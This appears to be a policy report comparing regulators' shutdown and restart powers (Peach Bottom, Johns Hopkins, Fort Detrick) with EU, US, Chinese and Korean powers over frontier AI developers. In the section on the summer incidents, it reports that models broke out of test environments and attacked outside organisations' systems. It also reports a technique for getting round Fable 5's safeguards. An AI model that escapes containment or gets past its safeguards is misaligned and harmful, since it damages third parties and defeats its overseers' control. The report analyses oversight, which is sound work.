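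| Legal basis | Suspension of the assurance required for federal funding | Suspension of registration under the select agent rules | Immediate order for lack of "reasonable assurance" of safety | Corrective order under the reactor law |
| What stopped | Federally funded research on people | Work with select agents | Power operation of two reactors | Movement of nuclear fuel |
| What could continue | Research in enrolled patients' best interests; privately funded trials | Work with other agents | Refuelling, repairs and upkeep of the shut reactors | Work that did not involve moving fuel |
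| Duration | 3 days in full; 13 months with restrictions | About 4 months in full; 8 months in all | Just over 2 years for the first reactor | 2 years 8 months |
| Restart conditions | Accepted plan, more boards, full review of each study | Correction of deficiencies; site visit | Accepted plan, carried out effectively | Evidence that improvements worked and would last |
| Inspection effort | 9 people for 3 days; later visit by 3 | Several inspections; hours unknown | 8,154 hours in 11 months | 4,268 hours |
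| Cost | $277 million a year in federal funding affected | Unknown | $58 million in 1987, plus a proposed $1.25 million fine | Unknown; plant already offline |
| Later record | Federal findings on another study in 2007 | All programmes running again by March 2020 | Security guards found asleep; finding issued in 2008 | TEPCO cleared to load fuel in 2024 |

### From a corrective plan to full operation

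A restart usually begins with a plan that the operator writes. The NRC told Philadelphia Electric to work out why its operators had been able to sleep on duty and what to do about it. The company drew nine issues from the order, traced them to four root causes and listed corrective actions for each, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). After the NRC accepted the plan, carrying it out became the main condition for restarting.

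The operator therefore writes many of the conditions it must meet to restart, and the regulator has to be willing to reject a weak plan. Philadelphia Electric submitted its first plan in August 1987. The NRC sent it back in October because the company had not dealt with its past inability to find and correct its own problems. Zech (1988), the NRC's chairman, told the Senate that the nuclear industry's own standards body was highly critical of a later version. The company's chairman and president retired in March 1988, and the NRC accepted a revised plan in October 1988.

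The regulator then has to check that the plan has worked. NRC inspectors watched all six of Peach Bottom's operating crews deal with emergencies on a simulator. One crew and a supervisor from another performed unsatisfactorily, and the company's own assessors did not at first notice how badly the crew had done, according to the NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance*. If the NRC had relied on the company's assessment, it might have let the weak crew run a reactor. Both crews did well enough after more training.

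Such checks take a lot of staff. The NRC spent 8,154 hours inspecting Peach Bottom in 11 months, equivalent to about five full-time inspectors. According to the NRC's *Minutes* (1989), a regional head at the agency said that its special panels for overseeing restarts were effective but used a lot of resources, and a new inspector needed about 18 months to qualify. A regulator that closes several sites at once may not have enough people to reopen them properly.

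The NRC let Peach Bottom restart in stages. The commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order in April 1989, as the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported. At first the company could run only one reactor, at no more than 35 per cent of its power. The NRC raised the limit to 70 per cent at the end of June. Before the restart, the new managers had only run a plant that was shut, and low power allowed the NRC to see how they ran a working one. As with the cap on Boeing's production, any increase depended on performance.

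Johns Hopkins also resumed in stages. When OHRP reinstated the university's assurance on 22 July, studies that a full board had properly reviewed within the past year could continue, as could low-risk studies that qualified for a faster review and had properly passed one. The rest had to wait for a full board to approve them. At Fort Detrick, the CDC partly lifted the suspension in November 2019 and fully restored the registration on 27 March 2020, after another site visit.

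Regulators watch more closely than usual during the early stages of a restart. NRC inspectors stayed in Peach Bottom's control room around the clock for more than five weeks after the restart. OHRP required monthly progress reports from Johns Hopkins, including board meeting minutes. It lifted the last restrictions in August 2002, after a follow-up visit. By then, the medical school had gone from two boards to four and hired more staff to support them.

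### Unclear criteria

The NRC had no written criteria for restarting a plant when it closed Peach Bottom. It also had no guidelines on when management problems were bad enough to justify a shutdown, and its commissioners could not agree on this, as GAO had reported in 1987. The agency adopted restart guidelines in March 1990, 11 months after Peach Bottom's first reactor restarted. They include approval of the operator's plan, inspections, an independent review and public participation, according to GAO. These steps set no standard for how good the management has to be.

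Equipment is easier to judge than attitudes. In April 1988 the plant had about 11,200 maintenance jobs outstanding, about 3,200 of them on safety equipment, and the company planned to finish all the safety jobs before it asked to restart. But the NRC also expected each operator to show "a positive attitude toward safety", which can't be counted. Some vagueness is probably unavoidable, because a company could complete every item on a precise list while its managers went on ignoring problems. However, vague criteria make it hard for a company to know how long its plant will stay closed.

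### Pressure to reopen

A closed organisation has strong reasons to press for an early restart. Philadelphia Electric reported shutdown costs of $58 million for 1987, or about $210,000 a day. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the NRC later proposed a $1.25 million fine. The fine equalled about six days of shutdown costs, but the NRC still thought it worthwhile as an added deterrent to other companies.

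Johns Hopkins received more money from the National Institutes of Health than any other medical school, including $277 million for research on people, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. The university called the suspension "unwarranted" and potentially devastating for trials already under way, according to News On 6's *JOHNS HOPKINS' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death* (2001). It submitted a corrective plan two days after the suspension, and OHRP accepted the plan the next day, although the university still disputed two of the main findings. OHRP cannot have examined the plan very thoroughly in a day. The quick decision was less risky because, under the continuing restrictions, many studies still had to pass a proper review before they resumed.

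The Japanese authority resisted the pressure for longer. TEPCO wanted to restart a reactor in October 2023, but in May the authority kept the ban in place after finding that the company had not corrected some of the problems, according to Jiji Press' *柏崎原発、運転禁止を維持 テロ対策不備、再稼働不透明* (2023). By the time the authority lifted the ban on 27 December, its inspectors had spent 4,268 hours on the case, according to the industry association JAIF. The authority lifted it because it concluded that TEPCO could now detect and correct a decline in security before it became serious, and that this system was taking root, according to its decision, 原子力規制委員会's *東京電力ホールディングス株式会社柏崎刈羽原子力発電所に対する原子力規制検査の対応区分の変更* (2023).

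The Nuclear Regulation Authority then moved TEPCO's plant from the fourth inspection category straight to the first, in which the operator makes improvements on its own. On the same day, the authority's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said of TEPCO's culture and internal communication, "We are only at the starting line." If so, an intermediate category with more supervision would have been easier to justify.

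*柏崎刈羽原発の核燃料移動禁止命令の解除への抗議と撤回の要請* (2024), by the local women's group いのち・原発を考える新潟女性の会, protests that the authority cut the inspection short. The group's best argument concerns the cause of the failures. Inspectors had found that TEPCO's efficiency drive affected repairs to the intruder detectors, and the group wanted the authority to consider whether this broke the 2017 promise by TEPCO's president to put safety before economy. According to the group, the authority refused because it regarded the failures as a security matter. If cost-cutting was the underlying cause, it could lead to failures elsewhere in the plant that a security inspection would miss. As in Romania, where restart conditions follow from the inspectors' original findings, repairs may not go beyond the problems the inspectors identified.

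### Repairs on paper

The Johns Hopkins medical school's boards began to review the suspended studies within days. *Human Research Subject Protections Under Multiple Project Assurance (MPA) M-1011* (2001), a letter OHRP sent in October, describes some of these reviews. On 24 July one board approved a study even though the investigator had told its members, "you don't have the whole protocol." One member thought the consent form was inaccurate but did not want to hold up the study, and said, "We should fix it later." At another meeting, a board approved cancer trials without a cancer specialist present.

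The boards were now holding the full meetings that OHRP had required, which on paper corrected the main fault. But the requirement also gave them a reason to hurry, because each study stayed suspended until they approved it. OHRP found the problem in the minutes it had demanded. It commended the separate board at the Bayview Medical Center, which had approved the fatal study, for the quality of its new reviews.

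Written procedures had also misled OHRP before the suspension. In July 2001, it told the university that the policies and earlier reports it had read did not show that most studies never came before a full board. OHRP had learned this only through its visit, with its interviews and recordings.

Even a real improvement can fade. Philadelphia Electric had promised in its restart plan to assess its own radiation protection. The assessments were thorough for a few months, until two key people left their posts. A junior engineer took over, and the company stopped formally tracking the findings as tasks for managers. The NRC was still inspecting the plant intensively at the time.

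Guards at Peach Bottom later slept on duty too, under a different owner. In February 2008 the NRC issued a finding against the company but neither fined it nor stopped the plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. The campaign group pointed out that in 1987 operators had slept deliberately, and managers had known about it and tolerated it. That probably explains much of why the NRC responded differently, although a sleeping guard also threatens a reactor less than a sleeping operator does.

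### When the work produces knowledge

A power company can usually buy electricity elsewhere while its plant is shut, but a hospital that stops a trial cannot buy the result. Even a short interruption can waste years of work, because a trial may lose some of its value if patients miss doses or measurements, even if it resumes. Future patients may lose the most from the delay, though they have no part in the dispute between the regulator and the institution.

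Suspending research can also harm participants, because some depend on a trial for treatment. OHRP therefore let research at Johns Hopkins continue for people who had already enrolled if it was in their best interests. New participants could join only in extraordinary cases that OHRP had approved in advance. The exemption for enrolled participants suited a seriously ill patient who was responding to an experimental drug, but it would not have covered a healthy volunteer like Roche, who had no medical reason to stay.

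OHRP could not assess 15,000 people itself, so it let the university decide which participants qualified. The university could decide for all the participants in a trial as a group. This meant relying on the university's judgement, which OHRP had just found deficient. As a check, OHRP required the university to submit a list of every suspended study by 10 August and explain how it had decided which participants could continue.

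Stopping unsafe work with dangerous pathogens protects staff and the public now, but it could also delay a treatment they may need later. In 2019 the Fort Detrick institute had announced an experiment to test an Ebola treatment on infected monkeys, according to ABC7. A regulator could let the most valuable projects continue under outside supervision, but that would do little good if every project relied on the same faulty wastewater system.

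Some tasks must continue during a shutdown. The NRC required Philadelphia Electric to explain how it would meet safety requirements while its reactors were shut, because the fuel in a shut reactor still gives off heat and needs cooling. A laboratory can lock its samples in a freezer, but staff must either feed and care for infected animals or kill them and dispose of the bodies safely. Several of the violations at Fort Detrick concerned infected monkeys. An order to stop such work must therefore specify which tasks will continue and who may do them, and often the only people available will be the staff whose training the inspectors criticised.

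## Penalties and stop powers that already apply to AI developers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models and ask them to take a model off the European market, but so far it has only asked questions. California can penalise a frontier developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the maximum penalty for one violation is about what Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earns in eight minutes. Neither the EU nor California clearly has the power to stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

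### The Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. *Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires these providers to test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties cover much of what a safety management system does at a chemical plant. The European Commission's AI Office enforces them.

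The Office has four main powers. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Under *Article 92* it can evaluate a model, either to investigate systemic risks or because the company's information is not enough to judge compliance. Under *Article 93* it can request measures, up to the withdrawal or recall of a model. Under *Article 101* the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, for example by breaking the Act, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure.

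Suppose a developer promises to test every model before release but skips the tests for one model to meet a deadline. The AI Office would probably start with an informal discussion, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the Office's "first tool of choice". If that failed, the Office could demand the test records, and gaps in them might be enough to prove the breach.

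Evaluations are more useful when a company ran all its tests but they missed a dangerous ability. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to examine the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Office require as much access as the company's own employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numerical values that training produces). The Office can also make the company switch off any logging that would track what the evaluators do.

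Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission cannot yet enforce these duties for every model. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The AI Office also has few staff, with 36 in its evaluation unit when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An inspection as intensive as the one at Peach Bottom would occupy about a seventh of the unit for 11 months. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose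 models by 2030.

### Whether a management failure is enough for a restriction

Under Article 93, "where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk";
- (c) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

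The developer that skipped its tests has probably breached Article 55, which point (a) does not mention. Articles 53 and 54 set out duties for general-purpose providers more widely, such as keeping technical documentation. Point (b) could apply only after an evaluation had raised serious concern about the model itself. Point (c) has no condition of its own.

On a broad reading, the Commission can therefore restrict a model because its provider breached Article 55, as long as the restriction is necessary and appropriate. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, supports this reading. As reproduced by Springlex (2024), the recital describes mitigation, restriction and recall as ways to enforce the Act's obligations. It ties mitigation to "identified systemic risks" but sets no such condition for restriction or recall.

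On a narrow reading, the Commission must show a serious systemic risk before removing a model from the market. Without that requirement, it would need more evidence to make a company add a safeguard than to remove the whole model, which the legislators probably did not intend. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, has said that the office may restrict a model's availability "in extreme cases", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

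The broad reading fits the words better, but the practical difference may be small, because a court would ask why a restriction was necessary and the Commission would struggle to answer if it could not point to a danger. The obvious remedy for the skipped tests is to run them, but Article 93 does not clearly allow the Commission to request this without an evaluation, because point (a) omits Article 55. The Commission could fine the company for the breach, or ask it to withhold the model until it had completed the tests.

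A breach of the Code of Practice is weaker grounds for a sanction. The Code is voluntary and explains how to meet the Act's duties. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A company that breaks it can still try to show that it complied with Article 55 by other adequate means. But signatories promise to go ahead with developing, marketing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. The Act does not state this condition as directly. Keeping this promise would sometimes require a company to stop training, even though Article 93 does not expressly empower the Commission to demand this.

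Article 93 is also weaker than the Seveso Directive, which says authorities "shall" prohibit operation. Under Article 93, the Commission "may" make a request. A company that intentionally or negligently ignores the request can be fined, but the fine is capped. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount of a penalty, but it does not provide for a daily penalty like the one OSHA can charge for failure to abate.

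The most important limit may be that the Commission restricts a model, whereas deficient management is a fault in a company. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says a provider can respond by saying it has shut down one model and is using another. Bus companies escape orders in much the same way by reopening under a new name. The developer's next model would come out of the same testing process, and the Commission might have to start again.

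The Commission can avoid this problem by negotiating. If a company offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The commitments could cover how the company tests all its models. They could also serve as conditions for a restart, which Article 93 does not otherwise provide.

### Urgent orders

The procedural regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening proceedings for a fine. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears to show one before the company has answered it in full. But the matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety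 or another public interest that the Act protects.

Skipping tests could count as the infringement but would not normally make the case urgent. The Commission would have both an infringement and urgency if outside researchers had also found that the untested model could help someone make a biological weapon. EASA's suspension of Pakistan International Airlines likewise involved both an unresolved SMS finding and an acute safety concern.

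A company facing such an order could reasonably object that it goes beyond the detailed rules the AI Act authorised the Commission to write, which cover evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine. Keeping a model off the market is arguably a new power rather than a rule of procedure. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict models and that the regulation only adds a way of doing so quickly. But Article 93 refers to requests, whereas an interim measure is an order.

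### The first requests and the summer incidents

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers. They could be as important here as they were at the Odfjell terminal, because outsiders cannot easily see whether a company follows its own framework.

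Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The safety questions are mostly about management and resemble those an auditor would ask about a safety management system.

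By then, several developers had lost control of models during tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). On 18 September, Google reported that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

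In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause in AI development so that safety research could catch up. A Commission spokesperson responded that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, Soares reported. The Commission already had the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but did not use it.

Instead it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had already asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

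Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

A model's escape does not prove that a company's safety management is deficient, just as one leak does not prove it at a refinery. A missed report is easier to classify. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required after an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. That looks like a failure to follow a procedure, and the evidence is simple. But the omission began before the Commission could impose fines, so OpenAI could argue that a penalty would be retroactive.

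### Whether the Act covers testing

Before the Commission can penalise anyone for the escapes, it has to show that the Act applies to a model in testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Two provisions support Scannell's position. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are marketed. If a model in testing is not yet legally a general-purpose model, Article 55 does not apply to it.

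A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for giving someone the power to act, but neither exclusion contains an exception for escapes. Both exclusions depend on whether the developer has marketed the model, and a model that breaks into a company's computers has not been supplied to that company in any ordinary sense.

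The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The Commission told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. On this view, once a company markets a model, the AI Office can review whether the company managed the risks properly throughout that period, including during tests. The exclusions would then protect experiments that never led to a product.

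The Commission has a good case if the models, or later versions of them, afterwards went on sale in Europe, but Scannell is probably right if they were never released. The AI Office could also avoid the question by examining what the two companies changed in their management of models already on the market. As signatories of the Code, both promised to reassess their risks after a serious incident.

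### Whether the Act covers internal use

A company can use a model for a long time before anyone outside sees it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but the AI Act does not address internal use as clearly. Pistillo set out the arguments for and against reading the Act to cover it.

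The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". An American developer that gives its staff in Paris an internal coding assistant would seem to fit this definition. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties for general-purpose models also cover models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union.

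The objections are strongest for the most worrying use, where a developer uses a model to help build its successor. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and a developer could say that building the next model qualifies. Pistillo replies that a model staff also use for legal work or customer support is not exempt, because research is not its sole purpose. But a company could keep one model strictly for research, and the exemption would give it a reason to do so.

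The Act's recitals are ambiguous about models with systemic risk that are used only internally. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A lawyer can read that sentence as an exception to the exemption, or as applying only to models the Act already covers.

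Where a model is trained and used may decide more cases than any of this. If a developer trains a model in the United States and only its American staff use it, "own use in the Union" is hard to establish. Even if the Act did apply, withdrawal and recall make sense only for a model that customers have. To limit internal use, the Commission would have to request mitigation measures under point (b), after an evaluation had raised serious concern. Pandit suggests that these could include cutting the model's internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem. That would in effect be a partial stop order, though the developer's research could continue.

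### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law aimed at frontier developers, followed by New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework.

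Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million that only the state's attorney general can sue for. The same maximum applies to failing to publish a proper framework or report a critical safety incident. The developer that skipped its promised tests has more clearly broken the law in California than in the EU, because the attorney general would not have to prove that the model was dangerous or argue about how to interpret the law.

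The law does not define what counts as one violation. If a company skipped five promised tests, the attorney general might claim $5 million, and the company would answer that it made one decision and so committed one violation. OSHA faces the same question when it cites each instance of a violation separately.

SB 53 penalizes developers that lack a safety framework or don't follow the one they have, but not developers that follow an ineffective one. Developers also decide what to promise in their frameworks, and can change them as long as they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer worried about penalties can therefore either test more or promise less. Regulators of chemical plants reduce this problem by prescribing what a safety management system must achieve, whereas SB 53 mainly requires developers to describe their approach.

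California's SB 53 provides for penalties but does not authorise a court to stop training, internal use or deployment. New York's legislature came closer to a stop power in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act only with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

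### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no special power over AI safety, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer may be deceiving customers if it tells them it tests every model but does not. On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised by Bot Mutiny.

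The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can order the company to stop the practice, ask a federal court for an injunction, and seek penalties if the company later violates an order. Most cases settle, and settlements can include terms the agency might have had trouble winning in court.

One such settlement came close to a stop order for deficient management. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used the technology to look for shoplifters without testing its accuracy, properly training staff to use it, or monitoring how often it produced false matches. An SMS auditor would look for the same failures. But the FTC could also point to actual harm, because the system had already led employees to accuse innocent customers. Facial recognition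 was also a side activity for Rite Aid, and a frontier developer would fight much harder against an order to stop using its main product.

State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws. California's unfair competition law allows injunctions and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and it treats breaking another law as an unfair practice. The attorney general could therefore argue that a breach of SB 53 justifies an injunction, even though SB 53 itself provides only for a penalty. The developer would answer that the legislature meant the penalty to be the only remedy. If a court accepted the attorney general's argument, it would be more likely to order the company to follow its framework than to shut down its operations. Such an order could still require the company that skipped its tests to withhold a model until it had run them.

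### China and South Korea

Chinese regulators can suspend an AI service over management failures. Under the interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, the authorities first warn a provider and order it to correct a violation. If it refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The provider's duties include handling complaints and, for services that could influence public opinion, carrying out a security assessment. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms go further and require companies to have internal systems for reviewing algorithms and responding to incidents. Suspension is a possible sanction under those rules too. But both sets of rules mainly concern content and services for the public, and the 2023 measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in China.

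South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to requiring a safety management system. Developers of the models trained with the most computing power must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a system for managing safety incidents. If a developer breaks this duty, the science minister can order it to stop or correct the violation. The developer could comply by setting up the missing system, so the order would not necessarily require it to stop running the model. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so the minister would have to rely on the company wanting to stay on good terms with the government.

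### Fines compared with revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That averages about $185 million a day over the 92-day quarter, or $128,000 a minute. The table shows how long it would take at that rate for the company's revenue to equal each maximum penalty.

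| Penalty | Maximum | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, disobeying an order | about $20,000 | 10 seconds |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, 3% of an assumed turnover of $5.6 billion | $168 million | 22 hours |
| EU, 3% of an assumed turnover of $68 billion | $2.04 billion | 11 days |

The two EU figures differ because the limit depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, presumably the year before the Commission's decision. A decision in December 2026 would therefore use turnover from 2025. If Anthropic had earned $1.4 billion in every quarter of that year, the limit would be $168 million. If it earned $17 billion a quarter for a full year, the limit for a decision in the following year would be about $2 billion. When revenue grows twelvefold in a year, a limit based on the previous year's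 turnover falls far behind the company's current size.

Revenue also has to cover a company's costs, so these fines would affect it more than the times suggest. It is better to compare a fine with what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose that skipping a set of tests lets a developer release a model two weeks early, and that each of those days brings in an extra $20 million, for a total gain of $280 million. By the deterrence condition, neither a $1 million penalty nor an EU fine of $168 million would outweigh that gain, even if the developer were certain to be caught. The $2 billion fine would outweigh it if the developer thought it had at least a one in seven chance of paying it.

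A restriction could cost far more than a fine. If we assume, only for illustration, that a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, losing that market would cost about $37 million a day and more than $168 million within five days. The loss would keep growing, whereas a fine is a known amount that a company can weigh against the benefits of an early release. A restriction on one model would cost less, especially if customers switched to another model from the same company.

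## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models and the emergency powers proposed since

On 12 June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two of its newest models. No American law on AI gave the government that power, so it used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners. Members of Congress have since proposed three bills that would let the government stop AI work directly. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would also send licensed assessors to examine how developers manage safety. But under the bill as drafted, a developer could reject all of its assessor's recommendations and keep releasing models without paying a fine.

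### Eighteen days under export controls

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

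CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic presumably could not tell that evening which of its users were American. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A company with such checks could have kept serving Americans. By Anthropic's account, the order also left American employees free to use the two models internally and to train new ones.

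The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique led the model to find a few minor software flaws, all already known, and it said other public models could find them without any bypass. This is Anthropic's own account, written within hours of the order, and the government may have had evidence it did not share.

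Anthropic mainly objected to the standard for recalling a model. Its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal way around them. But every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps. Anthropic argued that if one such gap justified a recall, the standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". A regulator could reasonably answer that a more capable model needs better safeguards than its rivals, because anyone who gets past them can do more damage. Without knowing what the government had seen, it is hard to say whether that answer would have justified this order.

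The company also objected to the procedure. It said it supports letting the government block unsafe deployments under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that the directive met none of these conditions. Access partly returned later in the month, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

The government's finding concerned two models and, by Anthropic's account, did not allege any deficiency in the company's safety management. A finding about management would have had wider consequences. At Johns Hopkins, the finding that the review boards were deficient stopped far more research than the study in which a volunteer had died. If officials had thought that Anthropic tested its safeguards badly, they would have had the same reason to worry about its other models, which the order did not cover.

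### A deficiency finding under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that they had drawn it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The details below come from the text dated 22 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

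Section 5 applies to "very large" frontier developers, defined as those that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an assessor licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The assessor would judge the developer's frontier AI framework, its governance, and how it monitors and reduces risks. The assessment would cover internal use as well as release to customers.

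The standard requires a developer to reduce risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is easier to meet for a developer that expects large benefits from its models. One that hopes to cure diseases could pass while leaving out a cheap safeguard, because the benefits would outweigh the risk either way. The assessor would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and nobody has much experience of doing that.

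Suppose an assessor finds that a developer runs every test its framework promises, but that the tests for help with biological weapons are too weak to show what its models can do. The assessor recommends better tests and advises the developer not to release its next model until it has run them. The bill then sets these deadlines:

- On 1 March, the assessor sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
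- By 15 March, the developer must tell the assessor in writing what it has done or intends to do to carry out the recommendations. It replies that it will phase in the new tests over a year and release the model on schedule.
- By 22 March, the assessor must give a signed opinion on whether this is adequate. It concludes that it is not.
- By 31 March, the developer must report to the Under Secretary, summarising the findings and including the assessor's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

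The developer meets every deadline and releases the model in April without carrying out the recommendations. The Under Secretary can order another assessment, which will confirm this, but on the most natural reading, the developer has still not violated section 5.

### What the bill would punish

Section 5 sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The penalty applies to a developer that does not hire an assessor, denies the assessor access, fails to respond or publish on time, refuses an extra assessment, or misleads the government in its report. A developer that responded three weeks late could owe $21 million. The penalty does not cover inadequate risk mitigation, so a developer that responded on time could reject every recommendation and owe nothing.

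A government lawyer could argue that a flat refusal is not the kind of reply the bill requires, because section 5 refers at one point to "corrective action obligations" and the reply must describe what the developer is doing "to implement" the recommendations. But this would be a weak basis for a fine, and the rules on assessors' licences suggest otherwise. An assessor normally loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately controlled, but keeps it if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. The drafters evidently expected some developers to ignore their assessors, and they attached no penalty to doing so.

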